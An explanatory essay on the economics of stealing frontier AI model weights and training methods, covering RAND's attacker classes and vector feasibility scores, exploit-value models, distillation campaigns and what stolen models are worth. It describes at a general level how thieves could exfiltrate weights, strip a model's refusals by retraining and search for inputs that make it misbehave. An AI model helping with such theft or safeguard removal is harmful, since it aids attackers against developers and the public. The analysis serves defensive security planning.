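# The security economics of raising attackers' costs against frontier AI developers

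## What would it take to steal a frontier AI model, and who could do it?

Security economics studies how costs and incentives shape attacks on computer systems and the defence against them. One of its newer subjects is the frontier AI developer, a company such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI that trains the most capable AI models. Each holds a small number of files that a rival firm, a criminal group or a foreign government could copy and use, and the most valuable of these contain a model's weights. No developer claims it can stop every attempt by a rich state to copy those files. A more modest aim is to make theft use up so much money, skilled labour and hacking tools that fewer attackers try and fewer succeed. How realistic that aim is depends first on what a thief has to do and who can do it.

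### What the thief is after

A large language model produces text by performing an enormous number of multiplications and additions on its input, using numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time, as the model processes vast amounts of text, to improve its predictions. After training, the weights are stored as an ordinary but very large file.

A model's weights file holds the result of almost everything its developer spends on training. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids those costs, along with the cost of the staff and infrastructure behind the training.

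A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, because the file works wherever it is copied. A developer can monitor how customers use its model and train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can run the model on other machines, out of the developer's sight, and remove the refusals with a little retraining. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy for severe risks from its models, gives this removal of safeguards as a reason to protect weights. A stolen copy also cannot be recalled. By 2024, RAND had counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cited were about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

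The thief also needs chips to run the model, its architecture (the design that determines how the weights fit together), and some skill in machine learning. RAND put the cost of running a large model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, about three quarters of a word), so modest use is cheap, though serving millions of people would take a great many chips. The architecture is much harder to keep secret than the weights, because many employees have to know it, an engineer can carry it in memory, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who was lead author on RAND's report, called these requirements "fairly small potatoes" beside the work of producing the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich,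 Steratore and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that a stolen training method is useful only to a thief with the computing power, data and engineers to train a model with it, whereas a weight file is usable at once.

### Exploits, insiders and exfiltration

Some mistakes in software let an outsider do things its makers never intended. An exploit is a working method or program that uses such a flaw to gain access or control. In the Triangulation attack, for instance, attackers used exploits to infect the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a security company, with spyware.

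What an exploit can do depends heavily on who else knows about the flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know of or has not fixed. Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL software that many websites use to encrypt their traffic, was a zero-day until its disclosure in 2014, and attackers had reportedly been using it for months by then. It then became a known vulnerability, meaning a published flaw, usually with a fix that some users have not installed. Known vulnerabilities can remain useful to attackers for years. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, even though a fix had been available for more than two years.

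An insider is someone with legitimate access who steals for an outsider or helps one, such as a researcher who copies the weights in return for a bribe. Nevo showed Rodriguez and Harris how quickly this risk grows as more people have access. If 50 employees can read the weights, their employer is 98% sure that each one is honest, and their choices are independent, the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36%. That leaves a chance of nearly two thirds that somebody leaks the weights. Nevo thought few chief executives could name 50 people they trust that much.

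Once inside, an attacker has to get the data out, a step called exfiltration. A well-documented example is the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019 and which investigators attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers hid a backdoor in updates to a widely used software product, which 18,000 organisations installed. From these they picked more than 200 targets, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. Their program stayed inactive in each victim's network for about two weeks, then contacted servers the attackers controlled and sent back emails, documents and certificates. The operation went undetected for about 14 months. Model weights are harder to move than emails because a frontier model takes up terabytes. RAND considered this size an advantage for defenders, since large transfers are easier to notice or block.

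A real theft would involve several such steps. The attacker would have to get into the network, move through it to the weights, defeat any encryption or hardware protecting them, and avoid detection throughout. Each step may need its own exploit.

### RAND's scale of attackers

For its 2024 report, RAND's team sorted attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, with help from 32 people it interviewed (31 according to the report's conclusion). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government national security officials, six security specialists from industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies, and two insider-threat specialists.

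| Class | People and time | Budget for the operation | What the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has far less money and skill, but has access |
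| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | State resources such as legal cover and interception of communications |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

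The classes describe operations, so one state can mount operations of several classes. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations that the most capable states prioritize most highly. The budgets count spending on a single operation and exclude the tools and staff a state already has, which is one reason RAND distrusted cost estimates for attacks.

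The team also listed 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. A vector qualified if the team found evidence that someone had used it in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for secret cases. The experts then judged how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 (up to a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%). One vector from each category gives an idea of the range, with the scores that RAND printed:

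| Category (number of vectors) | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising existing credentials (4) | Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | Code flaws in that system | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Finding a less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
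| AI-specific vectors (5) | Planting code in machine learning software the developer uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Unauthorised physical access (7) | Direct access to sensitive machines | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Supply chain attacks (3) | Tampering with services and equipment the developer buys | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
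| Human intelligence (5) | Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Each score estimates the chance that a single operation of that class succeeds with that vector against an average technology company with only basic security, so the scores do not apply to a company that has invested heavily in defence. The exception is a vector aimed at a particular protection, where the experts assumed that the company had that protection. "Success" means a useful step towards the weights, and an attacker might need several. The scores also already account for the attacker's willingness to go ahead, given the cost and the risk.

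Read this way, the full list suggests that states are not the only groups that could steal model weights. Bribery and individual zero-days both score 4 for OC3, the class of criminal syndicates. Stronger classes have more reliable routes, with two of the 38 vectors earning the top score at OC3, nine at OC4 and 20 at OC5. A steady supply of zero-days scores only 2 for OC3, but 4 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. Nevo suggests why in his interview. Chinese regulations oblige researchers and firms with a presence in China to report the flaws they find to the government, which in his account passes them to its hacking units. A strong enough attacker can also break into the channels through which other people report flaws to software makers.

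RAND counted eight vectors as likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. They include getting an agent hired by the developer, pressuring the company through some hold over it, reading secrets from a machine's power use or radio emissions (a side-channel attack), breaking in with armed force, and reconstructing a model's weights from its answers. A ninth vector in RAND's table also fits this description: military takeover, which scores only 1 for OC4 and 2 for OC5. A company that plans only for criminals has no reason to guard against any of these.

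### How far the experts agreed

The numbers are expert opinions, not counts of attacks. Most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and RAND's team took the rough centre of their views, discarding any that known attacks contradicted. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. They also agreed more about ordinary hacking than about physical break-ins, supply chains and spies, and disagreed most about side-channel attacks and the large-scale supply of zero-days. Nearly all agreed that insiders were a serious danger, and the consensus was that nobody could be sure about the AI-specific vectors.

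So the scale is least certain where it matters most for defending against a rich state. RAND thought any error was likely to be an underestimate of the threat, because the strongest operations seldom become public and states have often used methods years before others discovered them.

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to match the five classes of attacker, with each level adding protections to the one below. A system at SL3 "can likely thwart" OC3 operations, and RAND uses the same wording for each of the first four levels. For SL5 it uses weaker wording, that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable.

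Other organizations and researchers now use RAND's scale. Google bases its security goals on it, adopting RAND's aims but not its lists of measures, and recommends SL4 for a model that could fully automate the work of the company's AI research teams. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts requirements for the top level on behalf of a nonprofit task force that wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. It assumes the same attacker as RAND, with 1,000 people, years of work and up to $1 billion. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply RAND's five classes, unchanged, to the theft of training methods.

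### The dispute

Some of the experts RAND interviewed maintained that no system could ever present a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation. Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* describes the broader pessimistic argument, which Brundage rejects. On this view, the security that AI companies can afford will not keep sophisticated states from stealing the very powerful systems that are coming. The companies admit this, and while some are gradually working towards that standard, others do not aspire to it. Traditional security measures also suit the industry badly. Requiring government security clearances for everyone involved, for example, would exclude the many non-citizens on whom these companies depend. If a determined state will take the weights whatever the developer does, heavy security slows research and costs money without preventing the theft.

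The opposing view is that imperfect security can still be worth having. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national programme that would protect AI systems from "the overwhelming majority of threat actors" and keep open the option of stopping the most capable states as well. On this view, security should be judged by how many thefts take place. A developer that can defeat criminals and routine state operations has stopped most possible thieves, and a state that still wants the weights must make the theft one of its few top-priority operations, committing people and exploits it could have used elsewhere.

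## How is the cost of an attack measured?

People who argue about whether a theft is too expensive often mean different costs. One is the price of a hacking tool, and another is the value of what a spy agency could have done with the same staff. A defence can raise one without changing the other.

### Cost to break

Cryptographers judge a cipher by estimating what an adversary would spend to break it with the cheapest equipment and the best known methods. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed the same test for ordinary software. The cost to break a system is the least anyone can expect to spend finding and exploiting a flaw in it. The owner can compare that cost with the value of what the system protects. A system that nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to guard $100 from an adversary who wants money.

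Schechter added in a footnote that the rule holds only if the attacker cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts. Ten thefts of $100 cover the $1,000 cost, and an exploit for a popular program may work on thousands of victims.

The paper also suggested how to measure the cost to break. A company can offer a fixed reward for every flaw in its product, repair each one and keep paying until the reports stop. It can then claim that breaking the product costs at least as much as the reward, because anyone who could find a flaw for less would have collected the money. Buying an exploit for a rival's product sets an upper limit on the cost to break that product, since a criminal could have bought the exploit at the same price. The encryption company RSA had already offered up to $200,000 for breaking its keys.

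Rewards for finding software flaws are a good way to measure the cost of attacking a product that strangers can take home and test. They are less informative for an AI developer, because the cheapest way to get the weights may be to bribe an employee, and a reward for software flaws would not show this. An insider already has access that an outsider would have to pay for, so the lowest cost "for anyone" may be much lower than the cost for an outside hacker.

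### What an exploit is worth to a thief

Schechter and Smith's *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (2003) models a thief who reuses an exploit for an unreported flaw in a widely installed program, robbing one victim after another until somebody notices how the thief gets in and the maker fixes the flaw. Five quantities describe each theft. The example values below are only for illustration.

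| Symbol | Meaning | Example | What affects it for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | Loot: the value of a successful theft to the thief | $10 million | What a stolen model is worth, given the cheaper substitutes; sanctions on products made with it |
| Pf | Chance that the attack fails | 0.5 | Layers of defence |
| Pc | Chance that the thief is caught and punished | 0.01 | Attribution and indictments |
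| F | Size of the punishment in dollars, including any confiscated loot | $10 million | Prison terms, fines and sanctions |
| Pd | Chance that using the exploit exposes it, so that the flaw is fixed | 0.25 | Monitoring, and how quickly victims share what they find |

On average, one theft earns the thief (1 − Pf)·L − Pc·F. With the example values this is half of $10 million, minus 1% of $10 million, or $4.9 million. The exploit survives each theft with probability 1 − Pd, and the thief can then use it again. Schechter and Smith first assume an endless supply of equally attractive victims, so the thief's prospects are the same after every theft that leaves the exploit undiscovered. If E is the expected profit from all the thefts still to come, then

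E = (1 − Pf)·L − Pc·F + (1 − Pd)·E

Moving the last term to the left leaves Pd·E on that side, and dividing by Pd gives the value of the exploit:

**E = ((1 − Pf)·L − Pc·F) / Pd**

Dividing by Pd is the same as multiplying by the average number of thefts before the exploit is discovered. If Pd is 0.25, the average is four thefts, and at $4.9 million each, E is $19.6 million. The attack is profitable if the thief can find or buy the exploit for less than E. E should therefore be compared with the price of a zero-day, the cost of finding one (which AI may reduce), or the bribe an insider would want instead.

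Some terms affect E far more than others. Doubling Pd to 0.5 halves E to $9.8 million, and raising the chance of failure from 0.5 to 0.75 has a similar effect, lowering E to $9.6 million. Doubling the punishment lowers E only to $19.2 million, because a 1% risk of losing $10 million costs the thief an average of $100,000 per theft. At that risk, the punishment would have to reach $500 million to cancel the gain. Schechter and Smith concluded that defenders who cannot catch a thief, perhaps because the thief is abroad, can still cut the thief's income by discovering the exploit sooner.

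Real victims differ, so the paper also compares the orders in which a thief could rob two of them. If one robbery does not change the odds of the other, the thief earns more by starting with the victim that has the higher ratio of expected profit to the chance that robbing it exposes the exploit. Suppose one victim offers $10 million with a 50% chance of exposure and another offers $3 million with a 10% chance. Robbing the $3 million victim first yields $12 million on average, against $11.5 million for the reverse order. Good monitoring can therefore make a thief leave a rich company until later, and the exploit may no longer work by then. This does not help against a thief who wants only that company's files.

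### Why criminals skip most targets

Economists distinguish between total, marginal and opportunity cost. The total cost of an attack includes everything the attacker paid to prepare for it, such as finding the flaw, writing the exploit and training the staff. Marginal cost is the extra cost of one more attack for an attacker that already has its staff and tools. Opportunity cost is what the attacker gives up elsewhere by using its people and exploits on this target. Suppose a gang buys a browser exploit for $500,000 and uses it on 50 victims, with $2,000 of work on each. The total cost is $600,000, but the 51st victim costs only another $2,000. If the gang could have earned $5,000 by doing that work on another target, the opportunity cost is $5,000.

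Costs like these explain why most internet users escape harm in any given year even though they neglect basic security. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) pointed out that a mass attack has to be profitable on average, not just in a few lucky cases. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

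Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014) distinguishes automated attacks from those that take work on each victim. An automated attack, such as a bulk phishing email, costs little more to send to two million people than to one million. An attack that takes work on each victim has to be aimed well. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the criminal needs one success in every 20 attempts. The criminal then has to find a visible trait that is 500 times as common among the worthwhile victims as among everyone else. Such traits are very hard to find, so most of the people worth robbing are left alone. According to Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), targeted attacks make sense only when the value is visible and a few victims hold most of it.

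An attacker who targets a frontier AI developer avoids some of the costs that other criminals face. Everyone knows which companies have the best models, so the attacker spends nothing on finding a victim, and most of the value is in a few files. Many criminals also struggle to turn access into money, since banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, but a thief who wants to run the model doesn't need to sell it. That thief only has to compare the value of the model with the cost of breaking in. Brundage sets the goal of making it cost much more to steal the weights than to recreate them.

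Herley wrote about criminals who want money, and accepted that a defender facing a sufficiently motivated attacker has to block every attack. But the argument also implies that cost would place no limit on a state only if the gain were infinite or the attack free. Herley thought neither was ever true for criminals. A state may value a model very highly, but its supply of skilled hackers is still finite.

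Ordinary victims are also losing some of the protection of being too much trouble to attack. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, tested language models on half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. The models found over 600 passwords for roughly $60 to $100. A conventional tool found about half as many for $1.50, but the researchers expected language models to keep getting cheaper. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, expected AI to expose many companies with weak security that attackers had not bothered with before. The danger for an AI developer is that some of its suppliers may be among them.

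### What one more attack costs a state

RAND's 2024 report objected to measuring security by the price of an exploit, such as an estimate that it costs $500,000 to buy or develop one that lets an attacker run code remotely through the Chrome browser. The report argued that states routinely develop and maintain such capabilities and can use each of them many times, so one more attack costs them much less than the full price. A state might steal a model's weights without buying any new exploits. Carlini and colleagues left states out of their analysis partly because states "already have all the resource they could need".

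The objection is strongest for flaws in software that nearly everyone uses. RAND separates these from flaws that an attacker looks for after choosing a target, which are harder to reuse. Schechter and Smith had noticed the same thing about business competitors, who also want one particular victim. A competitor's cheapest way in may be through how the victim has configured and connected its systems. Few other organisations have the same combination, so the attacker may be unable to spread the cost of finding it over several thefts.

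A state that wants one developer's weights is in much the same position as the competitor. It may already have the browser exploit, but it still has to learn the developer's network, find the weights and get terabytes of data past the developer's controls. Custom defences raise these costs. A thief can buy a packaged security product and practise against it, so Schechter and Smith expected tools that attackers cannot obtain to work best, though they are also the most expensive.

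Using an exploit has a cost even if the state already owns it, because each use risks exposing a flaw that the state could have used in other operations, as RAND acknowledged. Suppose there is a one in four chance of losing the Chrome exploit during the theft. If the state can buy another for $500,000, that risk costs it $125,000 on average. If it cannot find a replacement, it risks everything the exploit would have earned later. For the thief in the earlier example, that is $19.6 million, so the average loss is $4.9 million. The price of an exploit can therefore overstate or understate the cost of using it once, depending on how easily the attacker can replace it.

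Skilled people are scarce as well. Murphy and Stone argue that a shortage of trained attackers, rather than of vulnerable companies, has kept the number of cyberattacks down. They cite research finding that turning a flaw into a working exploit takes about three weeks on average, and that vulnerability researchers remain useful for only about three years. Much of their argument concerns criminals, and a state can train and keep far more staff than a gang can. But an operation in RAND's top class, OC5, needs dedicated teams to tailor their research to the target, and a team working on an AI developer cannot work on a foreign ministry or an arms manufacturer at the same time.

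How much this deters a state depends on its next best use for the team. If the state ranks a frontier model above everything else it could steal, whatever it gives up is worth less to it than the model, so the scarcity of teams mainly protects targets further down its list. AI could weaken the constraint further by doing some of the work that now takes skilled people.

Higher costs can reduce theft even when they do not stop the attacker from trying. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) analyses a race in which an attacker and a defender both search for a flaw, and the attacker decides how much effort to spend. The attacker gives up if the defender's rate of finding flaws, multiplied by its rate of repairing them, reaches a threshold of v·r/c, where v is the value of the prize, r is how productive the attacker's searching is, and c is the cost of its effort.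 Below the threshold, the attacker's chance of success is 1 minus the square root of the ratio of the defender's product to the threshold.

If the defender is a quarter of the way to the threshold at which the attacker gives up, the attacker succeeds half the time. Doubling the attacker's costs halves the threshold and reduces the chance of success to 29%. Doubling them again makes the attacker give up. But the threshold also depends on the model's value, so if the model then became four times as valuable, the attacker's chance of success would return to 50%.

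## What is a stolen model worth, and what are the cheaper substitutes?

Developers can raise the cost of stealing a model, but the model's value to a thief depends largely on what the thief could get elsewhere and how soon everyone else will have something as good.

### What a thief saves

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. These figures give outsiders a better idea of the training costs that a thief avoids.

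Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If training achieves 40% of that speed and a chip rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. That is less than the nearly $200 million that RAND cited for Gemini Ultra, a much weaker model from 2023. The largest models may cost more. In a comment on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's biggest, Fable and Mythos, could have exceeded 10^26.

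The $140 million is also what a developer with Anthropic's methods would pay. Kaplan credited better algorithms with much of the recent progress, and a rival with older algorithms needs more computing power for the same result. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of roughly three each year between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival whose methods were a year out of date would pay about $420 million.

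Neither figure includes salaries, failed runs or experiments before the final run. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, and said this excluded earlier research. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek has spent well over $500 million on hardware in total.

### What a state could do with the weights

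Selling access to a stolen model is probably the worst use of it. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price, and that the developer could respond by releasing its best model. The size of the market makes the chip shortage plausible. Fireworks, one of the companies that run open models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*). A thief who sold access publicly would also risk exposure, because the developer could have trained the model to respond to a secret phrase that identifies copies. Banerjee guesses that another state might pay over $100 million for the weights, but the buyer would face the same shortage of chips.

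A state could get more from using the model itself. Hacking takes relatively few chips. At RAND's 2024 estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a hacking unit that used 10 billion tokens would spend less than $50,000. The state could also remove the model's refusals and use it for surveillance and weapons research, without the developer being able to watch. It could try millions of inputs to find some that make the model misbehave, and those inputs might then work on the same model when the developer's customers use it, including government agencies.

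AI research may be the most valuable use of a stolen model, and it is also where a shortage of chips matters most. Banerjee imagines a thief stealing an unreleased model that makes its developer's AI research five times as fast. But a state with a tenth of the developer's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies of the model, with a tenth of the computing power for the experiments those copies designed. The model would still help the state's research, but far less than it helps the developer's.

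### How quickly the prize loses value

Companies now publish the weights of models not far behind the best. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days earlier a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on Artificial Analysis's index of test scores. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its score matched what Claude Fable 5.1 had achieved 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier open models were 71 to 130 days behind when they came out. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives two estimates of the gap, both about four months.

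A thief who takes the best public model gets a lead of a few months over anyone who waits and downloads an open one. Suppose that lead is worth $1 million a day to a state, and open models catch up 93 days after the stolen model's release. A copy taken on the day of release would be worth $93 million, falling to $33 million if it were taken 60 days later.

Stealing a model may take longer than its lead over open models lasts. An operation in RAND's OC4 class takes a year and one in OC5 takes several, so open models would probably overtake a particular model before a state could finish stealing it. The state would do better to seek lasting access to the developer's network and copy whichever model is newest.

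Unreleased models keep their value longer. Raschka noted that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Anthropic's data support this. The Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), highlighted three internal models on Kaplan's charts, dated August, September and November 2026. Anthropic had released none of them by early December, and the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. A thief who stole the November model would be ahead of both Anthropic's paying customers and everyone using open models.

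### What the next-best route costs

A state that wants a capable model does not have to steal one. Suppose stolen weights would bring it benefits worth Vt at a cost of Ct, and its best alternative would bring benefits worth Vs at a cost of Cs. Theft is the better choice only if Vt − Ct is greater than Vs − Cs. Rearranging this gives a ceiling on what the state should spend on theft:

**Ct < Cs + (Vt − Vs)**

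If the alternative is just as good, the last term is zero, and the state should pay no more for theft than the alternative costs. Otherwise it should also be willing to pay for the difference in quality. If a model is worth $1 billion to a state that could get $900 million of the same benefits from a free open-weight model, the state should spend at most $100 million on stealing it. That would still cover ten OC4 operations at RAND's full budget of $10 million each.

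The most a thief would spend on stealing a model depends on who the thief is. A state with plenty of chips and good engineers can train its own model, and can easily afford $140 million for the final run. A state that cannot buy enough chips may be unable to train one at any price, which raises the amount it would spend on theft. But it also has fewer chips to run a stolen model on, which lowers the value of the weights.

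An open-weight model is free apart from the chips needed to run it. Cloutier and colleagues judged that two of them, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. A spy agency can also run an open model in private and remove its refusals, which are the features that make stolen weights attractive to it. The advantage of stealing a frontier model is that it is a few months ahead of open models in ability. That lead could matter a great deal in hacking if the newest model can break into systems that the previous one could not. The gap is wider, at about six months, for a state that refuses to depend on Chinese models.

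### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs to copy part of its ability. A company sends the stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Doing it to a competitor's model usually breaks the terms of service.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling US models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, these companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies listed 12 models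 that DeepSeek had distilled and 18 that Moonshot had, including Claude Fable 5, which they said Moonshot used to train Kimi K3. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and concluded that it significantly shortened development and reduced its cost, but did not estimate by how much.

The companies reportedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where requests come from. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports, citing the advisory, that the resellers charged a fraction of the official price and that MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

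Distillation data is cheap. In an earlier report obtained by Fox News, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange returned 1,000 tokens, and tokens cost $25 per million, the campaign would have cost about $400,000 at list price. A state could spend 25 times as much on an OC4 operation to steal the weights and still fail to get them. Government penalties and the work of managing so many accounts would add to the cost of distillation.

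Some of the advisory's claims need caution. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 first appeared, so the agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes. The agencies also wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld noted that this is an inference, not a documented finding.

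A distilled model is an incomplete copy, and the buyer gets only training data and still has to pay for its own training run. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memo that distilled models "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost (*U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, Axios, 2026). According to *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (Washington Examiner, 2026), he also wrote that they do not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals. Much of what a distiller wants is the model's reasoning, which teaches a method as well as an answer, and developers try to hide it. DeepSeek tried to get around this by asking models to describe their reasoning step by step. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, October 2026) reports that the security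 firm Xint found a flaw in one of OpenAI's processes that let researchers move reasoning traces between models, which could make distillation cheaper.

Developers can also make distillation more expensive. The agencies recommended that developers look for suspicious accounts, share their findings with each other, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers without telling them. A distiller who cannot trust the answers has to pay to check them. But a large legitimate customer can look much like a distiller, and might get worse answers without knowing why.

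### Stealing ideas instead of weights

The remaining route is to steal the methods used to produce the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these algorithmic insights, meaning techniques and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. They range from a training trick that can be explained in a few sentences to software with tens of thousands of lines of code. Their study drew on 20 experts, half of whom met in San Francisco in May 2025, and identified 44 attack vectors. Most came from RAND's earlier list of ways to steal model weights. Six were new, including getting employees to talk, reading their screens over their shoulders, and approaching former employees.

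The size of a weight file helps defenders protect it, but doesn't help them protect ideas. Experts at the workshop warned that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the basis of modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Several attack vectors were feasible even for OC1, the class of amateurs with $1,000, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These work mainly because of defenders' mistakes.

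A stolen method can also be worth more than a stolen model. A weight file gives a thief one model, which open models may match in a few months, but a better training method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. Someone who stole it before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have made every model they trained later much more useful. The advantage lasts until others find the method or something better, which may take weeks or years.

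Developers act as if their methods are worth a lot. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions suggest that the methods are valuable but do not measure their value, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not try to price any particular idea.

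### Does guarding the weights only shift the theft?

Better protection around a model's weights can, to some extent, push attackers toward other methods. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Mahmood described distillation as one of several methods that Chinese companies and the Chinese state could use, alongside traditional espionage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights to level 4 and its ideas only to level 2. That would give a state an obvious reason to target the ideas.

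A thief who would have preferred to steal a model's weights gets less from any substitute, or it would have chosen the substitute first. The loss may be small for a model that has been on sale for several months, because the thief can distill it or download an open model almost as good. If the model is unreleased, the thief can't get answers from it to distill, and no open model has matched it yet, so the thief has to steal the methods and train its own model, which takes a lot of chips and time. Money spent on security therefore probably protects more value when it goes to a developer's newest internal models.

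Closing one of the other routes can also make stealing the weights more attractive. If the agencies are right that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, the gap between open and closed models is short partly because of distillation. Stopping distillation would widen that gap, which would make stolen weights worth more.

Defences against the theft of weights and the theft of ideas also overlap. RAND's levels for protecting ideas start from its levels for protecting weights and add more measures, since weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. Vetting staff and limiting what each person can see make both kinds of theft harder.

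### Undisclosed weaknesses

Developers now also hold secrets that a spy agency would value even if it didn't want an AI model. For example, a developer that uses its models to find software flaws may have accumulated zero-days.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected algorithms. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. Two US government statements had already referred to the discoveries on December 2, and the Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) noted that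 they differed in tone. The NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", while three agencies said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat.

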